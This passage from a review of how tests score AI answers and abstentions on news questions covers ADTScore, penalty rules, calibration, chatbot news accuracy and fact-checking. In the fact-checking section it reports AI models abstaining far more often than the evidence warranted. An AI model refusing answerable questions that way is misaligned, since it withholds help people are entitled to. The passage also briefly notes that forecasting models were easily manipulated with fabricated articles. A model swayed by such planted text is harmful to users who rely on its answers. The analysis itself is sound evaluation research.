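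Khoeurn and colleagues also had people judge whether replies to the unanswerable questions were refusals. The judge model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, matched 45 of 80 human verdicts, and the keyword rule matched 67. This does not show that rules are generally better than judge models, because the rule looks for a phrase that the single-search system was told to use. It would probably do worse on a chatbot that abstains in its own words. Nobody checked how well the rule separates hedges from answers, the distinction that matters most for MARO.

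## How answers and abstentions are scored, and whether the score measures calibration

The simplest score for a test with an "Unanswerable" option is accuracy, the share of items on which the model chose the right option. On *NEOQA*, accuracy would not be useful for ranking models. The main test has 5,959 items, and 4,802 of them are unanswerable, so a program that always chose "Unanswerable" would be right 80.6% of the time without reading any articles. Qwen2.5 32B, which had the best overall score in the main experiment, chose the right option on about 48% of the items. *LiveFact* has the same problem, since always answering "Ambiguous" scores higher than every model at the earliest cut-off.

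When every question has an answer, accuracy counts an abstention as an error, so guessing can only help a model's score. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". They argue that this rewards developers for building models that guess.

The same researchers measured the effect in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They had Google's Gemini 3 Pro answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain if its two answers were inconsistent. Accuracy fell from 71% to 61%. The paper's scores also imply that wrong answers fell from about 28% of the questions to 9%, an improvement that accuracy does not measure.

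### ADTScore

As a harmonic mean, ADTScore combines accuracy on answerable items (A) and accuracy on unanswerable ones (U) like this:

ADTScore = 2 × A × U / (A + U)

The published percentages for Qwen2.5 32B can be converted back into counts of correct answers. The model got 79.4% of 625 multi-hop questions and 67.3% of 532 time-span questions right. That is about 854 of 1,157 answerable items, so A is 73.8%. The same calculation for the four unanswerable types gives about 1,993 of 4,802, so U is 41.5%. The formula then gives 53.1, which matches the published 53.2 apart from rounding.

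A program gets an ADTScore of zero if it always abstains, because its A is zero, or if it always answers, because its U is zero. An ordinary average of A and U would give the abstaining program 50. Adding more unanswerable items of the same kinds would change plain accuracy but not the ADTScore.

However, a model can still gain under this formula by abstaining at random. A model that can answer every answerable question but decides by coin toss whether to abstain on each item would get 50% on both groups and an ADTScore of 50, although its abstentions have nothing to do with the evidence. Only two of the models in the experiment scored higher.

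This effect can be large. GPT-4 Turbo's published percentages imply an A of about 86% and a U of about 27%. If a program replaced a random third of the model's replies with "Unanswerable", A would fall to 57% and U would rise to 51%. The ADTScore would rise from about 41 to 54, slightly above the best published score, even though the model read no better. Replacing a random fifth of Qwen2.5 32B's replies would raise its score from 53 to about 56. A low ADTScore can mean that a model cannot tell when evidence is missing, or just that it abstains too rarely to score well under this formula.

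The formula also gives the two groups equal weight, even when one kind of error does more harm than the other. A model with 90% on answerable items and 50% on unanswerable ones scores 64.3, and so does a model with the two figures reversed. A newspaper that has to print corrections would probably prefer the second model, which abstains more, while a reporter looking for leads to check might prefer the first.

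Because the score gives the two groups equal weight, each item in the smaller group counts for more. *NEOQA* has about 4.15 unanswerable items for every answerable one, so one answerable item changes A by 4.15 times as much as one unanswerable item changes U. If a model's two accuracies are equal and it answers correctly whenever the evidence is sufficient, it raises its ADTScore by answering any item on which the chance of sufficient evidence is above 1 / (1 + 4.15), or about 19%. With the accuracies of Qwen2.5 32B, this threshold is about 43%, because a harmonic mean is more sensitive to the lower of its two figures. The instructions tell the model to answer only "with certainty", so an imperfect model that followed them strictly could score lower than one that answered when less certain.

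### Penalties and the confidence threshold

A scoring rule can instead penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues (2025) propose giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and minus t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1 stated in the instructions. Answering scores better on average than abstaining when the probability of being right is above t.

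To see why, suppose that a model's answer has a probability p of being right. Its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Abstaining scores 0, so answering has the higher expected score when p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) is positive, where p is the probability that the answer is correct and t is the confidence threshold. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > t(1 − p). The term −pt appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves p > t.

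Now take a guess that is right 53.6% of the time, as GPT-4 Turbo's were on *NEOQA*'s multi-hop questions with four options and no articles. Whether such a guess pays depends on the threshold:

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of the guess | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.536 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.072 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.856 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.640 | Abstain |

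*Why Language Models Hallucinate* lists the penalty for a threshold of t = 0.75 as 2, but this is a misprint, since the formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would mean a threshold of two thirds.

Other versions of the rule use different numbers but keep the same threshold. Kalai and colleagues (2026) give 1 point for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, because they find a reward for abstaining simpler to understand than a penalty. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − t for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t for a wrong one. At a threshold of 0.85, a right answer scores 0.15 and a wrong one −0.85. Each version is a shifted or rescaled copy of the others, so the best choice on any question is the same under all three.

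Without a stated threshold, a model has no basis for choosing how cautious to be, because the right level depends on how the answer will be used. The 2026 paper points out that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. In that paper's experiment, the researchers scored four models with a penalty of 1, first without the scoring rule in the question and then with it. GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 gained less. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, each scored below zero, lower than it would have scored by abstaining on every question.

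Unlike ADTScore, a penalty score depends on the share of questions that are unanswerable. Suppose, generously, that all of Qwen2.5 32B's failures on answerable items in *NEOQA* were over-refusals, which score zero under this rule. At a penalty of 1, the model would gain 73.8 points per 100 answerable items and lose 58.5 points per 100 unanswerable ones. It would outscore a model that always abstains only if fewer than about 56% of the questions were unanswerable. That limit falls to about 30% at a penalty of 3 and about 12% at a penalty of 9. In *NEOQA*, 81% of the questions are unanswerable, so the model's penalty score would be well below zero. Someone choosing a model for real questions would need to know roughly how often the articles fail to settle them.

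### AA-Omniscience: a penalty rule in use

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis uses a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The models get no articles and no search tool, so the test measures what they learned in training, not how well they judge evidence. They are told that they should answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than answering wrongly.

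The score is 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions. Partly right answers and abstentions count as zero. Because a wrong answer has a penalty of 1, the confidence threshold for answering is 50%. A model that always abstained would score 0 and would have placed fourth among the 36 models in the original results. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that even the model that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions.

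Scores have since risen a lot. The best model in 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a newer version without the questions that had become too easy, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54 and Claude Fable 5.1 has 46. The published figures also allow a rough reconstruction of how often each model was right and wrong, and of how the same replies would score under other penalties:

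| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | about 59% | 68% |
| Wrong answers | about 5% | about 22% |
| Score with no penalty | 59 | 68 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 (the published rule) | 54 | 46 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | about 45 | about 2 |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but Gemini 4 Carbon gives far fewer wrong answers. Their ranking depends on the penalty, and they would tie at a penalty of about 0.54. The last row is hypothetical, because a model told that the penalty was 3 might abstain more.

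Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. It is 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and, by the same reconstruction, about 69% for Claude Fable 5.1. A model that always abstained would have a perfect rate of 0%, so the figure means little without accuracy. The firm's overall Intelligence Index includes both. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience contributes 10% of the index and avoiding hallucination 5%, according to Raschka in *AA Intelligence Index*.

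### Risk, coverage and calibration error

A penalty rule scores a model at one confidence threshold, whereas a risk–coverage curve shows risk and coverage at every threshold. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. To draw the curve, researchers rank the model's answers by confidence, let it answer only the most confident ones, and then gradually let it answer more. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) similarly notes that training with one fixed penalty gives only one operating point on the trade-off between accuracy and coverage.

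Two other measures use the stated confidence directly, and lower is better for both. Expected calibration error groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, giving larger groups more weight. The Brier score, which El Lahib and colleagues used for forecasts, is here the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.

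In an invented example, three models give the same answers to 100 questions. They get 40 of the 50 easier questions right and 20 of the 50 harder ones, for a total of 60. The models differ only in the confidence they state. The last two columns give each model's total score under the penalty rule if it answers whenever its stated confidence is above the threshold.

| Stated confidence (easier, harder) | Calibration error | Brier score | Risk at 50% coverage | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.75 |
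|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 60% | 0.15 | 0.225 | 20% | +20 | +10 |
| 80%, 40% | 0 | 0.200 | 20% | +30 | +10 |
| 60%, 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 40% | +20 | 0 |

The model in the top row is overconfident by 10 points on the easier questions and 20 on the harder ones, an average of 15 points, or 0.15. Its risk–coverage curve is still the same as that of the model that states 80% and 40%, because both rank the easier questions above the harder ones. The model that states 60% for everything is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help it choose which questions to answer. If it answers half of them at random, 40% of its answers will be wrong. It has the worst Brier score of the three, because the Brier score penalises both inaccurate confidence and a failure to separate right answers from wrong ones.

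Overconfidence affects the penalty score only when it changes a decision. At t = 0.5, the overconfident model answers the harder questions because it estimates a 60% chance of being right, and it loses 10 points. At t = 0.75, both it and the calibrated model abstain on those questions and get the same score. A test that used only the 0.75 threshold would therefore not detect the overconfidence.

Coverage, accuracy and the threshold are connected by a simple formula, which Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, uses to compare models with constant abstention. Under the version of the rule that pays t for abstaining, a model gains:

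coverage × (accuracy on answered questions − t)

A negative gain means that the model's answers were right less often than the threshold requires. High accuracy on a few questions can produce a lower gain than moderate accuracy on many. At t = 0.5, the models in Moon's study answered 7% of the questions with 82% accuracy when the prompt told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", and gained 0.025 on average. Moon then replaced the models' own decisions with a rule to answer whenever a corrected estimate of their confidence was above the threshold. This raised coverage to 46% and the gain to 0.092, although accuracy fell to 71%.

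### Discernment, confidence and the choice of threshold

To abstain well in a test with news articles, a model has to distinguish sufficient from insufficient evidence. If the rule is a probability threshold, it also has to estimate its chance of being right accurately and apply the threshold to that estimate. A model can judge the evidence well and still estimate its chance of being right poorly. For example, a model that answered every answerable question correctly, abstained on all the others, and output 60% confidence for each answer would have a perfect ADTScore of 100 but a calibration error of 0.40.

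The cut-off for answering can change a score as much as discernment does. In another invented example, three models read 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable items and form exactly the same impression of the evidence:

| Impression of the evidence | Answerable items | Unanswerable items |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 50 | 5 |
| Nearly complete | 30 | 20 |
| Patchy | 15 | 35 |
| Inadequate | 5 | 40 |

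The models always find the right answer if there is one. They differ only in how good the evidence must look before they answer:

| Model | Answers if the evidence looks | A | U | ADTScore | Total, penalty 1 | Total, penalty 3 | Total, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | At least patchy | 95% | 40% | 56.3 | +35 | −85 | −445 |
| Cautious | At least nearly complete | 80% | 75% | 77.4 | +55 | +5 | −145 |
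| Strict | Complete | 50% | 95% | 65.5 | +45 | +35 | +5 |

The Cautious model scores 21 ADTScore points higher than the Bold model, although the two are equally good at recognising missing evidence. A developer could gain those points by changing the Bold model's cut-off, without improving its reading. The best cut-off also depends on the score, since the Cautious model scores highest on ADTScore and at a penalty of 1, while the Strict model scores highest at the higher penalties. With real models, a single pair of accuracies is not enough to tell whether a gap comes from better recognition of missing evidence or from a different cut-off.

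Language models have their own cut-offs for abstaining. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemma 27B could abstain but was given no threshold. Over 1,000 trials, it tended to answer unless its confidence was below about 39%. That cut-off would be too low under a penalty of 1, even if the model's confidence figures were accurate. In the same study, GPT-4o abstained too often when given an explicit threshold of 10%, declining to answer 47% of the items, according to Moon.

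Moon's own experiment suggests that small models hardly use a stated threshold. It covered 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which answered short factual questions without articles. At t = 0.75, the line telling the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised their average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should raise abstention or leave it unchanged. Without the line, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points. The 91% rate was therefore mostly a response to the wording and doesn't show that the models were following a strict rule.

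Inaccurate confidence does not seem to be the whole explanation. In a further test, Moon showed the models one of their own answers, told them the probability that it was correct, stated the threshold and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to estimate that probability themselves, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention rates by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues (2026) tested abstained more at higher thresholds, so the near-total lack of response may be limited to smaller models.

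### Does choosing "Unanswerable" measure calibration?

Full calibration applies to every level of confidence, so a weather forecaster's 20% forecasts have to be as reliable as her 70% ones. Kalai and colleagues (2026) also describe weaker requirements, such as the average forecast matching the overall frequency of rain, or the two matching on days when the forecast is above some threshold. A model's choice to answer or abstain provides even less information, because it shows only whether the model's confidence was above or below a cut-off. Together, these choices give one point on a risk–coverage curve, and many different sets of confidence figures would produce the same point.

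*NEOQA* is further from a calibration test than this, because it marks a true answer wrong if the articles don't support it. Suppose a model sees 100 items in which only the bridge fact is missing. It is 90% sure of each answer, and 90 of the answers are true in the fictional world, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated. *NEOQA* marks all 100 items wrong if the model answers and all 100 right if it abstains. The score can therefore go from 0 to 100% with no change in calibration, so these items test whether the model respects the required standard of proof.

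Confidence could instead mean how sure a model is that the articles establish the answer. *NEOQA*'s labels are then the correct outcomes, and a model that is 90% sure in each of the 100 cases that the articles are sufficient is badly miscalibrated. This definition is coherent, but it makes calibration about judging evidence rather than about being right.

A better argument for the option to abstain is that people who ask about the news usually need to make a decision. An editor, for example, has to print a claim or leave it out. If a model has accurate internal estimates but always states its best guess as fact, those estimates don't help the editor. Testing whether the model answers or abstains may therefore be more useful than testing the confidence it would report.

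Systematic failure to abstain can be good evidence of overconfidence, depending on which answers the model gives. When the answer was missing from the articles in *NEOQA*, most errors were distractors, which are false. A model that gives mostly false answers when told to be certain of its answer is overconfident in any ordinary sense. When only the bridge fact was missing, most errors were the original answer, which is true. These errors show a lax standard of proof but are weak evidence of overconfidence. A score that combines both kinds of item hides this difference.

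The results with stated penalties are more direct evidence of overconfidence, because every question had an answer and a true answer always counted as right. All four frontier models scored below zero at a penalty of 3, so fewer than 75% of the answers they chose to give were right, even though the prompt included the threshold. Kalai and colleagues (2026) call this strong overconfidence, which seems a fair description of the models' behaviour.

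It is less clear that the models overestimated their chances. Moon points out that a negative score alone cannot show whether a model lacked knowledge or made poor decisions. The models in that study often failed to apply the threshold even when they were told the probability. A model may estimate its chances fairly accurately and still not act on the estimate. To tell whether the models overestimated their chances, researchers would have to record each model's confidence as well as its choice, and repeat the question at several thresholds.

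The option to abstain is better for exposing overconfidence than for confirming calibration. Frequent wrong answers under a strict scoring rule count against a model, whatever the cause. But abstaining often is weak evidence of calibration, because a model may do so if it has a strict cut-off for answering, reacts to the wording of the prompt, or abstains at random.

### Would a probability be better?

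Because a single choice provides so little information, researchers could instead ask the model for a probability. They could then measure its calibration directly, and users could set their own thresholds for accepting an answer. But the model would still have to judge how much weight to give the articles, and it can misjudge this in much the same way as when it makes a single choice.

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, tested small models as forecasters on 500 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes, mostly from prediction markets. The models searched a collection of 17.4 million news articles. To keep out later information, Lu and Zhang dated each article by when a web crawler had saved it, and not by the date printed on it. The models summarised the relevant articles and then gave a probability of "yes". For comparison, two of the models also made forecasts without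 any articles:

| Forecaster | Average forecast | Brier score | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, no articles | 33% | 0.159 | 0.183 | 0.707 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with articles | 49% | 0.250 | 0.343 | 0.722 |
| Hermes 3 8B, no articles | 42% | 0.192 | 0.270 | 0.719 |
| Hermes 3 8B, with articles | 48% | 0.226 | 0.325 | 0.750 |
| Always 15% | 15% | 0.127 | 0 | 0.5 |

AUC is the chance that a question whose answer turned out to be "yes" got a higher forecast than one whose answer was "no", so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The articles improved it slightly for both models, but only about 75 questions had "yes" as the outcome, so the gains could be due to chance. Both models became clearly worse calibrated. With articles, they gave "yes" a chance of nearly 50% on average, but only 15% of the outcomes were "yes". Someone who knew that base rate and forecast 15% for every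 question would have had a better Brier score than any of the models. Market prices did better still, at 0.074, so the questions were fairly predictable.

The models seem to have treated coverage of a possible event as evidence that it would happen. The average forecast rose from 20% when the model had no articles to 46% when it had three to five. Some of the rise might reflect real differences between the questions in the two groups, but an average of 46% is hard to justify when so few outcomes were "yes". The same bias would produce over-confident answers in a test of abstention. In the bridge example, a model with this bias would treat the council's plan to reopen on 12 March as a strong reason to answer "yes".

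Lu and Zhang changed the prompt to tell Qwen2.5 7B that most such questions end in "no" and that coverage of a possibility is not evidence for it. They also let it keep fewer articles. Its Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.184, which was still worse than its score without any articles. All the forecasters were easy to manipulate with fabricated articles.

These models are small, and larger ones may weigh news better. Even with small models, researchers can see the error in a probability and correct it. If a model's forecasts are consistently too high, a program can estimate from past questions how much to lower them. Such corrections do not always work on new questions. When Moon fitted a correction on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another with a threshold of 0.75, the result was worse than always abstaining. A correction based on last year's news questions might fail in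 a similar way, because news changes constantly.

A probability also omits information that "Unanswerable" conveys. A 50% forecast on the bridge could mean that the model has no relevant article or has two good reports that contradict each other. In the first case, another search might settle the question, while in the second, someone would have to find out which report is wrong.

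## Errors of both kinds in chatbots, fact-checking and question resolution

A chatbot asked about the news usually has to find its own articles, so whether it has enough evidence depends on its search as well as on what newspapers have published. The same is true of fact-checking systems and of programs that use news reports to resolve forecasting questions. Models make both kinds of error in all three settings, but published scores often combine the two kinds.

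### Six chatbots and the day's BBC News

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots on news that was usually less than a day old. Each day from 9 to 22 February 2026, they collected articles from six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, wrote 25 questions a day for each service, 2,100 in all. Each question gave the date, asked for a detail such as a figure or a place, and had five options. The chatbots could search the web but had no option to abstain.

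The models got 88.1% of the questions right on average, from 69.0% for GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. Every model did worst on the Hindi questions, where they averaged 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% for the other services.

Three language models sorted the 1,497 errors by cause. In 38.8% of cases, the search had returned too little relevant material. In another 32.7%, the chatbot had found a source on the right subject that gave different details. Retrieval problems therefore explain 71.5% of the errors, although the split is approximate because all three models agreed on only 54.5% of the cases.

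A chatbot that answers after a failed search is over-confident, but this test required an answer. For example, GPT-5 was asked how many people the authorities had evacuated from the Moroccan city of Ksar el-Kebir. It found reports of 50,000, which was not an option, and chose 10,000. The BBC's figure was about 180,000. Given the evidence GPT-5 had found, "Unanswerable" would have been the right choice if the test had offered it.

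It is less clear what a model should do when its sources disagree. Asked how much the US had collected in tariffs the previous year, Gemini 3 Pro found figures of $240 billion, $264 billion, $287 billion and $320 billion. It chose $320 billion, while the BBC article gave $240 billion. Someone with only those sources might reasonably have abstained, even though a single BBC article would have settled the question. Abstaining would be an over-refusal if the evidence set is everything on the web, but not if it is only what the model found.

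In other cases, there was no obvious reason to doubt the model's source. One question, in Hindi, was about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian. GPT-5 answered about 10%, a figure it found on a website, but the BBC Hindi article gave 7%. An option to abstain would probably not have prevented this error.

Correct answers can also lack support. When Suzgun and colleagues turned off web search for the English questions, the models still got 51% to 61% right, far above the 20% expected from guessing. Some of the correct answers in the main test therefore probably followed failed searches, but the accuracy figures cannot be used to work out how many.

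### Abstentions in free text

To find out how much the answer options had helped, Suzgun and colleagues repeated the test on 6 April with and without them. Three language models graded the free-text answers. Accuracy fell from 86.9% to between 70.2% and 71.1%, depending on the grader, which is a drop of 16 to 17 percentage points. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, in *Commercial AI chatbots are becoming news intermediaries*, their project page, give the results for each model:

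| Model | Multiple choice, February | Multiple choice, 6 April | Free text, 6 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 92.7% | 78.0–78.7% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 92.7% | 78.7–79.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 97% | 82–86% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 93.3% | 75.3–76.7% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 81.3% | 64.7–66.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 69.3% | 45.3–47.3% |

The April results for Gemini 3 Pro cover only 100 questions, none of them in Hindi or French, while the other models answered 150.

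Suzgun and colleagues attribute the drop to the chatbots having to produce an answer rather than recognise one, and having no wrong options to eliminate. But free text also allowed the chatbots to abstain, and the graders counted replies such as "I could not find..." as incorrect. If the search had found nothing useful, that reply was appropriate. Nearly 30% of the free-text replies failed, but this figure is only an upper limit on the share of wrong answers because abstentions were not counted separately.

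### Questions with a false detail

On four of the days, Suzgun and colleagues also tested four of the chatbots on English questions with a false premise. Each question had one detail of a real event changed by Gemini 3 Flash and a sixth option, such as "Insufficient information to answer". In one example, a BBC article reported the Center for Progressive Reform's estimate that the White House had begun or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. The altered question asked for the Heritage Foundation's estimate instead, and 53% was one of the options.

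Suzgun and colleagues also recorded how often each chatbot pointed out or corrected the false detail in its reasoning. Each model answered 100 altered questions:

| Model | Original questions, correct | Altered questions, correct | False detail noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 92% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 19% | 36% |

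All four chatbots did much worse on the altered questions, and GPT-5 scored little better than the 16.7% expected from guessing among six options. With only 100 questions, each figure could be off by eight to ten points. Grok 4's lead over Gemini 3 Pro is probably real, but the difference between noticing 80% and 78% of the false details is well within that margin of error. The questions were all in English, and a single model altered them, so mistakes made by people might mislead the chatbots more or less often. The chatbots all date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

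### Was the sixth option always correct?

The meaning of these scores depends on which answers counted as correct. The paper's abstract equates accuracy on the altered questions with the "abstention rate", and one chart caption describes a correct answer as one in which the model abstains. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, also calls the measure "abstention" accuracy. The paper prints one altered question with its answer key, which marks the sixth option as correct.

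However, the paper also describes a response as correct if the model recovers the true facts despite the misleading question. Suzgun and colleagues use this to explain Grok 4's high score, suggesting that its search often found the right information even when it did not notice the false detail. If the sixth option was always correct, finding the original answer would have earned no credit, though Grok 4 could still have abstained because its search failed to confirm the false detail.

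The sixth option was probably correct for all or nearly all of the altered questions, though the paper leaves this unclear. If it was always correct, a program that chose it every time would score 100%, well above Grok 4. The original questions had only five options, so they do not show how often the models would have abstained when the evidence was sufficient. Grok 4 may have been better than the other models at recognising false premises, or just more willing to choose the sixth option.

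### Noticing the false detail but still answering

Gemini 3 Pro pointed out the false detail in 80 questions but answered only 55 questions correctly, so in at least 25 it pointed out the false detail and still chose a wrong option. The same was true of at least 32 questions for Claude and at least 17 for GPT-5. Grok 4 answered at least 11 questions correctly without pointing out the false detail.

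Suzgun and colleagues say Claude erred because it either failed to find the correct alternative or chose a wrong option despite flagging the problem. But if the sixth option was always correct, a model that had noticed the false detail only had to choose that option.

A model may instead correct the question and answer what the person probably meant. In one altered question, the chatbot is told that Jesse Jackson Jr. has died at 84 and must give his birth name. His father, the civil rights leader, was the one who had died. A helpful reply would point out the mix-up and give the father's birth name, Jesse Louis Burns. That name was one of the options, but the answer key accepts only the sixth option. In a free-text test, the same reply could count as an appropriate abstention, since the judge model that Kirichenko and colleagues used accepts corrections of false premises.

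GPT-5 replied that Jesse Jackson Jr.'s birth name was Jesse Louis Jackson Jr. and chose the option "Jesse Louis Jackson". Apart from the missing "Jr." in the option, the name was right for the person in the question. The main error was that GPT-5 did not correct the premise by saying he was still alive, which is a serious omission in a reply about someone's death.

The wording of the sixth option may also discourage a model from choosing it. "Insufficient information to answer" is an odd way to describe a case where the model has found the facts and they contradict the question. The option in the Jackson question was "None of the above", which means something different (see the comparison of formats). Another question was about the six survivors of an avalanche, but the other five options each listed nine people, so a model could rule them all out by counting, whether or not it had enough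 information about the survivors.

Sometimes a model's choice does not match its own reasoning. On a question in the main test about which department houses India's foreign intelligence service, GPT-5 chose the Ministry of External Affairs, then explained that the right answer was the Cabinet Secretariat, which was also an option. A model that writes its choice before its explanation cannot base the choice on anything it works out in the explanation.

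Suzgun and colleagues report that GPT-5 accepted false premises 64% of the time, but this is the share of questions in which it did not point out the false detail. A model can fail to point out a false premise without accepting it, for example by abstaining without giving the reason. In a chat, a reply that identifies the false detail is more useful than its score reflects, even if the model then chooses a wrong option, because the user can see the correction.

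### "Not enough information" in political fact-checking

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to rate claims that PolitiFact, a US fact-checking site, had already checked. For each claim, the models could choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on fire", or abstain by choosing "Not enough information". The main comparison covers 6,137 claims.

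In one condition, the models received only the claim and the name of whoever made it, although some could search the web. In the other, a search program also gave them the three, six or nine summaries of PolitiFact articles most similar to the claim. Each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, so a model with the right summary could copy it. The summaries raised GPT-4o's macro-F1 from 0.26 to 0.90.

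DeVerna and colleagues treated the evidence as sufficient if the summaries given to the model included the one for the claim, so they counted "Not enough information" as correct only when that summary was missing. They describe the precision and recall of the models' abstentions as "uniformly low".

The search found the right summary for 97% of the claims, and the models gave a verdict on about 90%. So out of every 100 claims, about 3 had insufficient evidence, and the models abstained on about 10. Even if they abstained on all 3 of those claims, the other 7 abstentions were over-refusals. Precision, the share of abstentions that were right, was therefore at most about 30%.

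Over-refusals were at least twice as common as over-confident answers in this test, although DeVerna and colleagues emphasise that models often fail to abstain when they should. Only 3 in 100 claims lacked the right summary, so at most 3 could receive an over-confident answer. The low recall is still a concern because the models often gave a verdict when that summary was missing. Such cases would be more common in a system with a poorer search.

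Individual models also appear to have abstained often. Given six summaries, DeepSeek-V3 matched PolitiFact's rating about 97% of the time when it gave one, averaged across PolitiFact's six possible ratings, but it was right on only 85% of all claims. It must have abstained on roughly 12% of claims, although the right summary was missing for only about 2%.

DeVerna and colleagues' definition of sufficient evidence is imperfect because it would count some reasonable verdicts as errors. Politicians repeat one another's claims, so a summary about a similar claim may be enough to support a verdict. A model with web search may also find the missing article.

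The instructions also set a different standard by telling the models to choose "Not enough information" if the summaries were not relevant to the claim. A summary about the same politician and policy can be relevant without settling the claim. A model that followed this instruction literally would therefore give a verdict in some cases where DeVerna and colleagues expected it to abstain, although their description of the label does require enough information to apply a rating reliably.

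The models chose "Not enough information" nearly twice as often for "Pants on fire" claims, and the search was also less likely to find the right summary for those claims. This suggests that the models responded to missing evidence to some extent. They may also have abstained because some of these claims are so strange that little else has been written about them.

Most of the claims were old, and PolitiFact had already settled all of them. DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test breaking news, where a fact-checker may have to wait for evidence. *LiveFact* comes closer to that situation. It concludes from GPT-5.2's results that leading models err mainly by being too cautious, but the evidence for this is weak.

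### Answers that go out of date

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, examines how chatbots' answers change over time. The charity asked several leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff then assessed the answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

Full Fact found that many answers were accurate, and that no chatbot repeated the main misinformation about the more sensitive subjects. But some answers gave old information as if it still applied, or missed a change in a policy or figure. Such answers are over-confident if the model has no evidence that the information still holds on the question date. They can also harm people who rely on them, for instance to find out what benefits they are entitled to.

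Several chatbots also described rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. When a question does not specify which part it is about, explaining how the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland would be better than abstaining, but a test with a single correct option would not allow that answer.

Asking a chatbot the same question every day can show whether its answer changes when it should. Full Fact assesses timeliness as well as consistency, which it defines as giving materially the same answer over time and to different wordings. The two can conflict. If a policy changes on a Monday, a chatbot that gives the same answer on Sunday and Monday is consistent but wrong on one of the days. A changed answer is a sign of unreliability only if the facts and the reports of them have stayed the same.

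A chatbot's default instructions may also affect whether it warns people that its information may be outdated. Suzgun and colleagues compared the instructions that Anthropic and xAI have published for their chatbots. Anthropic tells Claude to explain that it often cannot know about events after its training data ends. xAI describes Grok's knowledge as "continuously updated", with no strict cut-off, although Grok 4's training data ended in November 2024. Grok 4 nevertheless did better than Claude on the altered questions. Suzgun and colleagues do not attribute any difference in the results to these instructions, because the models also differ in their training and search tools.

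### Using news to resolve forecasting questions

Forecasting tests require someone to decide how each question turned out. A language model that does this is called a resolver. For a question such as "Will the bridge reopen by 14 March?", it can search the news after the deadline and return "Yes", "No" or an abstention, which is a statement that the question cannot be resolved.

*CruxBench* uses a resolver to test how well models identify useful questions about the future. Eight models each wrote 293 questions, one for each question taken from the prediction market Polymarket. For example, when the market question was whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by 31 December, Claude Opus 4.6 asked whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect. A model's question scores well if the market price moves a lot when its answer becomes known.

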